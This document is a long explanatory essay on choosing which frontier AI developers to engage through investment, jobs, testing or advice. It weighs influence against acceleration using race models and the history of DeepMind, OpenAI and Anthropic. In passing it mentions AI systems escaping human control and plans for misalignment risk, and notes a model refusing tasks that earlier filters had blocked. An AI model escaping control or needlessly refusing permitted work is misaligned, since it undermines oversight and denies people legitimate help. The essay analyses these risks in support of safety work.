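# Choosing which AI developers to engage, and the trade-off between influence and acceleration

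## What engaging an AI developer means, and who the leading developers are

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many researchers, donors and officials think such systems could cause a catastrophe, either by escaping human control or by giving dangerous abilities to people who mean harm, and they want to influence how the companies proceed. They can do this through laws or through engagement, which means working with a developer to affect its conduct through money, board seats, jobs, research, testing or advice. But what the developer gets from engagement can also help it build faster.

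Most of this effort goes to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### Why so few companies, and why their choices act as rules

Training a frontier model is one very long calculation that adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve its outputs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development, says this takes many thousands of advanced chips. A developer has to pay for those chips before it has a product to sell. It also needs people who can run the calculation without wasting computing time, and they learn much of that skill at companies that already train frontier models. Capital, chips and talent reinforce one another, since researchers join the companies that have chips,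 and the models they build attract more funding.

A newcomer can still catch up with the leading developers by spending heavily. In May 2026, a model from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), was 17th on a widely used ranking. By August, its successor matched OpenAI's flagship. Liu (2026) reported in *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* that, between those dates, SpaceX announced a $60 billion all-stock purchase of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, and SpaceXAI trained on trillions of words and word fragments of Cursor's data on how programmers work. Liu cautions that computing power and training methods also contributed. Very few organisations could afford such a purchase.

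Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the practices of the few leading firms tend to become the benchmark for the rest of the industry, because these firms lead in capability, market share and resources. Ball also observed that AI was spreading in the United States under very few rules written for it. Some American states have since passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but companies still make many decisions themselves, including what to train, which dangers to test for, when a result is bad enough to delay a release, and who may use the finished model and for what.

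In one small example, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra weaker safety filters than its predecessor had, while the model itself now refused tasks that the old filters had blocked. Such a change affects what customers can get help with in biology or computer security, much as a new regulation would.

### Forms of engagement

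Outsiders have several ways in, and a developer gets something different from each.

| Form | What the outsider does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Buys shares, sometimes with conditions attached | Money for chips and salaries, and a signal to other investors |
| Grant | Gives money to a nonprofit developer or to one of its projects | Money without loss of ownership, and the funder's endorsement |
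| Board seat | Votes on leadership, budgets and strategy | Expertise, contacts and the appearance of oversight |
| Employment | Works on safety, security, policy or the models themselves | Labour, ideas and help in attracting other staff |
| Shared research | Develops methods jointly or publishes useful ones | Results it can use, some of which improve its products |
| Testing | Searches models for dangerous abilities and failures | Specialist work, and a claim to outside scrutiny |
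| Advice | Comments on plans and policies | Knowledge, and sometimes cover for a decision |
| Public pressure | Criticises, campaigns, organises customers or staff | Usually nothing beyond publicity |

In practice, these forms of engagement overlap. A grant can come with a board seat, and a tester may become an employee. Public pressure differs from the others because a critic doesn't need the company's permission and contributes little to it.

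Employment is the form of engagement open to most people. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed it at length in 2023 and concluded that "it's complicated". It thought that staff who are not very senior will rarely sway specific decisions, but that good employees can become part of a company's "conscience", and that anyone who sees something seriously harmful can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. Some of the experts it consulted warned that people absorb the views of those around them, so an employee may come to care less about safety without ever hearing an argument for doing so.

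One reader of the review objected to the whole approach, arguing that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, had already "contributed massively to the safety-washing of the big AI companies" and should turn to outside pressure. Safety-washing is the use of visible safety work to gain staff, customers or political goodwill without reducing risk to match. 80,000 Hours replied that a careful company in the lead might greatly reduce the danger, so it would be strange to rule out working for one. They disagree about whether such a company exists and whether outsiders could recognise it, and 80,000 Hours admitted that it was "not really sure" about this.

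### Influence, acceleration and the counterfactual

Influence is a change in what a developer does that would not have happened without the engagement. A regular customer who asks a restaurant to list allergens, and finds them on the next menu, has had influence only if the owner would not have listed them anyway.

Acceleration means making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, at one developer or across the field. If the same customer lends the owner money for a second kitchen, and this lets a new branch open in March instead of September, the loan has accelerated the opening by six months.

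The counterfactual is what would have happened without the engagement. If a bank would have lent the restaurant the same sum on the same day, the new branch would still have opened in March. The customer's loan would not have accelerated the opening, although it may still have given the customer some influence over the menu. For an AI developer, the counterfactual can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from who else was offering money or skill, how soon and on what terms. Accelerating one developer also doesn't necessarily accelerate the field. Help for a company in fifth place may bring that company's plans forward by a year without changing when the field's first dangerous system arrives.

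Engagement can speed up development in three ways. The most obvious is by adding resources, such as money to buy chips or an engineer's working hours. 80,000 Hours advised its readers against jobs such as making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt very confident that the company was a force for good. Safety research can also speed up development. The review called the line between safety and capabilities research "extremely fuzzy", and work that gets a model to do what its users want also makes it easier to sell.

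Engagement can also speed up capabilities work through credibility and recruiting, though this takes longer. When a respected safety researcher joins a company, or a well-known foundation funds it, other candidates, customers and lawmakers take that as evidence that the company is responsible. Talented people who would have hesitated then apply, and some of them will work on capabilities. This can happen even if the safety researcher never does any capabilities work.

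The remaining route is through competitors. A developer that pulls ahead may provoke a rival to spend more or release sooner, or persuade a company with fewer scruples to enter the field. 80,000 Hours counted this among the main ways a leading company could do harm. It is also the hardest route to trace. For example, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released models on the same day in August 2026, according to Liu, which looks like a race, but companies that use similar chips and methods might well finish at similar times without provoking one another.

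80,000 Hours thought acceleration was probably bad, since a later arrival of advanced AI leaves more time to prepare, but it took the opposite case seriously. Faster progress by careful companies might keep careless ones out. A slowdown now might also lead to a sharper jump later, because the world's stock of chips would keep growing and researchers could then use all of it at once (a "hardware overhang"). The cases in later sections treat acceleration as a downside, though its size is open to dispute.

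### The leading developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading AI developers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon took third a day later with 61 points. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

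The order within this group changes quickly. On 27 October an older Anthropic model led the index. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took the lead by one point (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later Google was third again.

The order also depends on the test. Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested models on 206 hard tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's Astra came first with 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable second with 16.4%. Google's best model, which they called "decisively behind", came fifth with 10.9%. They add that safety filters lower the overall scores of Astra and Fable, so a developer can rank lower on this kind of test because it is cautious. Earlier in 2026 SemiAnalysis predicted the demise of Google's models, and its writers now say they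 were wrong.

For deciding whom to engage, membership in the leading group is a safer guide than rank within it. 80,000 Hours named the same three companies as the top labs in 2023. A job or board seat lasts for years, and no model has lately stayed in first place for nearly that long.

Two other American companies, Meta and SpaceXAI, are competing for a place among the leading developers. Meta launched its Muse Wonder models in October 2026 and said they can compete at the frontier, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). One of them led a single component of the October index. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 ranked behind only Anthropic in August, according to *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By late October, on a revised index with harder tests, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five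 places and Google the sixth.

These companies are ahead of the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or modify them. The gap matters for safety because, as Ball points out, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

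Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions in October, the best open-weight model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data and raise the scores of models that have seen them. "Some months behind" is therefore right, with three months near the low end and ten near the high end.

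### When AI does AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Models can attempt much of AI research, including reading earlier results, proposing changes to the training method, writing code, running experiments, and interpreting the data. If they do enough of this to speed up the work, the next model arrives sooner and is better at research, and the one after it may arrive sooner still. The process could stall because experiments take time and need chips, and new ideas can't be tested while the chips are busy.

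The lead would matter more because the leader could make more progress in the same time. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of the next, and its newest model triples the speed of its research. By the time the follower has a comparable model, the leader has done six months' work at the old pace. It is still two months ahead, but the difference in capability has tripled. The pace would also matter more, because a year's worth of progress would take four months, leaving testers, boards and legislatures a third of the time to respond.

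Current models differ most on tests that resemble research. In October the best closed model passed 63% of the tasks in a test of computer-based scientific work, against 34% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 13% for the best model whose weights anyone could then download. If research skill is what compounds, a three-month lag on a general index may understate the leaders' advantage.

Published rankings might not show the start of such a process, because they cover models that customers can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer can use its strongest model for research before selling access to it, so an outsider who waits for the rankings to show a decisive lead may begin engaging after the period when advice, a vote or a test result could have had the most effect.

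## The case for engaging the fastest developers, and how to weigh it against acceleration

### Early lists of candidates

In 2017, outsiders had no ranking of the leading developers. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) searched for every active project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, and found 45. They were mostly at universities and companies, and nearly all were in the United States or allied countries. The companies tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity, and they were more likely than the universities to work on safety.

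Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 projects in 37 countries. The field had hardly grown since 2017, for which their wider search identified 70 projects. They found no safety work at most of the 72. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, so they suggested that policymakers might concentrate on the larger ones.

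The advice was sound, but staff numbers were a poor guide to which large projects would matter. The four largest on the 2020 list were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, neither of which went on to build frontier models. Anthropic, whose model now ranks first, did not yet exist, so an outsider working from the list could have found only two of today's three leaders. Since then, the cost of chips has left only a handful of companies at the top, and the usual advice is to engage whichever is ahead. People give four reasons for this, and each has a serious objection.

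### The leader is likely to reach dangerous capabilities first

Ball argues that new capabilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier, where society is least prepared for them, and that watching the frontier gives governments a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do. A tester at the leading company can therefore find a dangerous capability before anyone else has it. If the first dangerous system escapes human control, or gives its owner overwhelming power, the fifth-place company's safety practices will make no difference.

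The objection to engaging the fastest developers is weakest-link risk, which depends on the least careful developer able to cause the harm, not on the leader. Suppose the leader trains its model to refuse requests for help in making a pathogen. If a follower reaches the same capability some months later without that safeguard, an attacker can wait and use the follower's model. Open-weight models are only months behind, and their users can remove the safeguards.

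How much the leading developer's caution matters depends on the harm. It delays misuse by a few months, which is valuable if somebody uses the time to prepare defences such as vaccines or software patches. For loss of control, the first system may matter more than later ones, especially if a safe first system could help contain them.

Weak evidence suggests that followers are also less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk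 was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held. In an exploratory analysis, they found that players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). A company's board may also behave differently from a person playing a short game.

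### The leader can spend its lead on caution

A company that is six months ahead can pause for five months to work on safety and still be in front, which is called burning the lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans, ordered from strong political support to almost none. Plan A requires international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work, and Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months to burn. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a mostly uninterested company. Engaging the leader is most useful in Plan C, where one company's decision determines how much time there is for safety work.

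Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a company might give up its lead out of self-interest. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety level, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the more capable firm is above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race. The leader advances to a certain distance above the safety level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the follower races the whole time. At intermediate danger, either pattern can be stable. Evidence that the danger is real could therefore change what a leader does without appealing to its conscience, if its managers believe the evidence.

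However, the lead may be too short to use. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, a fictional leader's rivals are three to nine months behind, but first place on the Artificial Analysis index can change within weeks. Although companies may have larger leads in models they keep private, even the two months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range seem too long based on the public record. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* notes that a company with a large lead could pause earlier, before its systems became so capable, but calls such a lead "pretty unlikely" under Plan C.

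A pause by one company also does not stop the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers during the period in which AI takes over AI research. Gan starts from an illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe, borrowed from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. If one developer all but stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule made all three all but stop, the risk would fall to 6%, about four times as large a reduction.

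The possibility of burning the lead also makes it less clear that acceleration is harmful. If engagement speeds up only the leader, by two months, its lead grows by two months. If it then pauses for two months, dangerous capabilities arrive when they would have anyway, and safety researchers have had better models to work with in the meantime. But the outsider speeds up the company now, and the company decides whether to pause only later, when it has the most to lose by stopping.

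### Other developers copy the leader

A third reason to engage the fastest developers is that, as Ball points out, the leading firms' practices tend to become the industry's benchmark. Anthropic has built much of its strategy on a similar idea. If rivals copy an improvement, it lowers the risk no matter which company reaches dangerous capabilities first.

Firms may copy a competitor's caution even without goodwill. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convince the others that it will move more slowly and carefully, they should slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A promise that the firm can quietly drop is unlikely to convince them.

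Rivals copy capabilities as well as safety practices, and they have a stronger incentive to copy capabilities. A new training method helps the company that copies it to win customers, while a month of extra safety tests costs it sales. Safety practices that take little time or money will probably spread more easily than the more demanding ones, which may be the most important.

Gan's results suggest that even the direction of the response is uncertain. When one developer slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the commercial prize for winning is large compared with the value each company keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With three developers, the threshold is a prize three times that guaranteed value, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's main case. Gan also finds that copying capabilities would be harmless, and even helpful, if it were complete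 and instant, because no developer could get ahead by racing. In practice, copying takes time, so there is still a reward for being first.

### Governments listen to the leader

Officials who want to know what AI can do, and what rules would be workable, ask the companies that build it. On 29 September 2026, the US President and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which Gan describes. Five of the companies develop AI (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes chips. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Someone who had persuaded two or three of them to accept outside auditors a year earlier might have helped make that promise possible.

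The accord also shows the limits of this route. Gan notes that it is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not address speed, which is roughly what one would expect from a text the companies had to agree to. Companies can have selfish reasons to support stricter rules, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. But Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who conclude that such rules could mainly protect incumbents' profits. An official or a company's adviser may find it hard to tell whether the company wants relief from competitive pressure or protection for its profits.

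The objection here is capture, in which an adviser gradually takes on the developer's views. 80,000 Hours heard this worry about employees, and it applies equally to a consultant who needs the next contract or a tester who needs continued access. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a related pattern in 43 role-playing games about the future of AI. Players running companies generally stressed safety to players running governments, but often neglected it inside the company. These are the organisers' recollections of games, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is in real companies. They do show how easily people fall into it under competitive pressure. A captured adviser can be worse than none, because officials take the adviser's presence as a sign that someone independent is watching.

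### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose the leading developer has a 40% chance of being the first to build a dangerous system, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. Engagement cuts that 10% to 9%, which lowers the overall risk by 40% of one percentage point, or 0.4 points. Suppose also that the risk rises by 0.1 points for each month that engagement brings dangerous capabilities forward. A two-month speed-up then adds 0.2 points, leaving a net reduction of 0.2. A four-month speed-up cancels the reduction entirely, and a longer one raises the overall risk.

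Suppose instead that the outsider engages a follower with a 5% chance of being first. The follower has done less about safety, so the outsider can achieve more there and cuts the risk from 10% to 7%. This lowers the overall risk by 5% of three points, or 0.15 points. Half a month of speed-up adds back 0.05 points of risk, for a net reduction of 0.1. Engaging the leader is twice as valuable, although the improvement at the follower is three times as large.

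| Assumption | Leader, net gain in points | Follower, net gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rivals copy half of the leader's improvement | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both speed-ups would have happened anyway | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| The follower is 30% likely to be the source of harm | 0.20 | 0.85 |

If rivals copy half of the leader's improvement, the risk also falls by half a point in the 60% of cases where another developer is first. That adds 0.3 points to the expected reduction and makes the leader a much better choice. This result assumes that nobody copies the follower. Because the follower's improvement is larger and nearly everyone else could copy it, engaging the follower would reduce risk as much as engaging the leader if rivals copied only about a seventh of that improvement. A small company that invents a cheap and effective safety method could therefore matter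 more than its rank suggests.

If the speed-up would have happened anyway, engagement adds no risk by contributing to it, and both engagements look better. But engagement looks worse if the leader would have made the safety improvement anyway. The outsider then gets no credit for the 0.4-point benefit, and if they did speed the leader up by two months, they have added 0.2 points of risk.

The last row of the table shows weakest-link risk, where harm can come from any careless developer, so what matters is a developer's chance of causing harm rather than its chance of being first. If the follower has a 30% chance of being the source of harm, engaging it offers a gain of 0.9 points before costs and is worth more than four times as much as engaging the leader. A much smaller change would also reverse the ranking. The two are equally worth engaging when the follower's chance is a little over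 8%, and no forecaster can reliably tell 5% from 8%.

The result depends just as much on how much risk a month of speed-up adds, and the example's 0.1 percentage points may be too low. Gan estimates how much a month of delay would reduce the risk during the period in which AI takes over AI research. In a version of the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe, delaying all three developers by a month lowers that chance by about 1.3 points, or roughly 0.4 points per developer. At 0.4 points a month, engaging the leader in the example would do net harm after one month of speed-up, and both engagements would be mistakes. However, Gan's overall risk is higher than the example's, and the estimate applies to unusually dangerous months. A month of speed-up today may add much less risk, unless it brings that period forward by a month and leaves less time to prepare for it.

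### Racing to the precipice

The example treats each developer's behaviour as fixed, but developers respond to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this interaction, which a lot of later work has revised.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams can't cause a disaster, whatever level of safety they chose.

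A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the benefit is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n. Benefit and cost are equal when

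s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity lower safety, and a greater role for skill raises it.

When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weak teams take the most risk. When everybody knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on how far ahead it is. It can afford s = Δ/e, where Δ is its advantage over the runner-up, again up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

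| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

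Today's developers publish test scores, so the last row is probably the closest to their situation. In that case, helping the leader is the safer choice in the model, because a wider lead gives it room to be careful. The same support for the runner-up would narrow the lead and make the leader take more risk. The model is also a reason not to found or fund another competitor. Later findings on the number of competitors are mostly consistent with this. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster, which rules out weakest-link risk, and much of the case for helping the leader depends on that assumption.

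### What changes when losers can do harm

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in Risky Technology Races*, drop both that assumption and the assumption that the most capable team always wins. Once luck plays a moderate part, a team that knows a rival is close no longer cuts corners on safety, because a small advantage isn't worth the danger. Revealing capabilities is therefore safer than hiding them, except in races where the stronger team almost always wins. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a model in which restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both results are reassuring for outside testers, whose reports would be a hazard if Armstrong and colleagues were right about information.

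If developers who lose the race can still cause disasters, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest shifting attention from weak developers to strong ones, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. In their model, this possibility makes followers more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose, but it makes leaders less careful by a larger amount, because they get less of the benefit of their own precautions. This argument answers the weakest-link objection only for followers who understand the danger and want to avoid it, since a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will not become more careful.

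Sharing safety knowledge may also fail to make AI safer. The model in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that safety breakthroughs always do so. A breakthrough lets a company build the same system with less risk, or a more capable system with the same risk as before, and competition pushes it toward the second. This is an example of risk compensation. A cyclist in a helmet may ride a little faster, though usually not so much faster that the helmet is useless. In a race between developers, however, risk compensation can cancel the entire safety benefit, as Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Training on human feedback is a possible example of risk compensation. It makes models more reliable and, according to *Notes on risk compensation*, may have made some companies comfortable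 with releasing more capable ones.

In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept their pace. But they respond by moving computing power into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction. On these figures safety research is well worth doing, but an outsider who ignores the response would overestimate the benefit by about a third.

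The model of Trager and colleagues implies that small safety improvements are worth most at careless developers, if those developers can be persuaded to use them. A careless company already builds the most capable system it can, so a safety improvement makes it safer without speeding it up. A fairly careful company has been holding back, and a small improvement may tempt it to hold back less, so only large improvements are sure to help there.

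*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to the decision an investor or donor faces, because it examines which of two competing developers should get cheaper computing power. A large enough subsidy to either one makes disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can turn its resources to safety, but few outsiders could afford that. With moderate subsidies, helping the more productive developer is better than helping the less productive one when more capable systems are much harder to make safe, though helping neither is best when the difficulty is extreme. When safety and capability go together and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the more productive one is worse, because its rival falls behind and cuts corners.

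Jensen and colleagues also test the common intuition that it is best to back the more careful company. If only the winner can cause a disaster, backing that company is right when the other thinks safety is trivially easy, but often reduces safety when the difference between them is modest. When "careful" means that a company expects a disaster to harm it more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one. A careless company with a comfortable advantage is under less pressure to skimp on safety, and its careful rival won't skimp much even when it is behind. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values, and did not prove that they always hold. If any developer can cause a disaster, even a very large difference in carefulness doesn't guarantee that the careful company is the right one to help.

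## Investing for influence: Jaan Tallinn, DeepMind and Anthropic

Jensen and colleagues modelled subsidies large enough to change which developer wins. Most investors put in far less money and hope to change a company by owning part of it. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, has tried this at two of the three leading developers, DeepMind and Anthropic.

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and was one of Skype's first engineers, according to Kahn's *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020). In March 2009 he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Tallinn had been sceptical, but the conversation persuaded him. He later co-founded two organisations that work on such dangers, including the Future of Life Institute, and put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, according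 to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023).

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a company is going to sell shares anyway, a buyer who is worried about AI keeps those shares from going to an indifferent one and gets a hearing from the company's leaders.

### A small stake in DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors took artificial general intelligence seriously. It first raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the American investor Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019). Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the technology would take too long to arrive. If Tallinn wanted to displace money from investors eager for faster progress, he came too late to displace Thiel's. People often name Tallinn among DeepMind's original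 backers, but he has said that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

A shareholder with 1% of the votes can block almost nothing. Under British company law, a shareholder needs 5% to force a general meeting and more than 25% to stop a change to the company's constitution. Investors in private companies often negotiate further rights, such as a veto over a sale, but usually have to exercise them as a group, and a majority can often compel the rest to sell. A small shareholder therefore depends on access and persuasion. Tallinn had some access, since Semafor describes him as a DeepMind board member as well as an investor, and a director sees the accounts, hears the plans and has one vote on the board.

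A shareholder's power also ends when the company is sold. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. After that, anything the early investors had wanted from DeepMind depended on the terms of the sale.

### The promised ethics board

As part of its purchase of DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. Three years later, The Guardian asked what had become of the board. Tallinn told the newspaper that, as far as he knew, Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", and that DeepMind took it partly because of the board. He added that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations".

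Giving up money for a safety condition is a real concession, but Tallinn's remark suggests that the founders obtained the condition without much help from a 1% shareholder. Investors like him may have done no more than accept a lower price without complaint, which shareholders who cared only about returns might have refused to do.

The public learned of the board through a leak, and DeepMind repeatedly refused to say who sat on it or what it discussed. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had convened and that its main purpose for the moment was to educate its members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board for long-term questions should put quality before speed. But DeepMind had set up a second board for its work with hospitals, whose named, unpaid members were free to criticise the company in public and planned to publish a yearly statement. The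 first board, which covered DeepMind's most dangerous technology, offered outsiders nothing comparable, so they could not tell whether it had ever changed a decision.

DeepMind's managers also sought legal protection by negotiating with Google for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The managers had little leverage because they were asking Google to give up control it had already paid for. They could threaten to resign, but Google would still own the company.

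DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman. Google called this an expanded role focused on science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the change reduced the lab's independence, and one of them called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The 2014 safety condition was a promise Google made to a company it was about to buy, and nobody outside Google could enforce it.

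### How distrust of Google led to OpenAI

The ethics board may even have helped to create a competitor. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best researchers in a single team. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby on a meeting of the board at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had used the meeting to "double-cross him". Rich, well-connected people who worry about AI are natural members of such a board, but they are also the people best able to start a rival if what they hear alarms them.

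Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, had raised the subject with Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman argues for founding an AI company the way Tallinn argues for investing in one. Both say that if something will happen anyway, it is better for a careful party to do it. But an investor who buys the last shares in a funding round keeps the next buyer out, while founding a new AI company doesn't stop anyone else from developing AI. Google carried on, and OpenAI could be first only by moving faster than Google.

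Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's founding traced back to an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding purpose, so he had a reason to make that purpose sound noble. An email he wrote in 2016, long before the lawsuit, is better evidence of what drove him. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", as Tom's Hardware reported.

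The founders' emails also show how rivals' spending can push a lab to announce a larger sum. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to emails that Fortune (2024) described. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, about a seventh of the announced figure.

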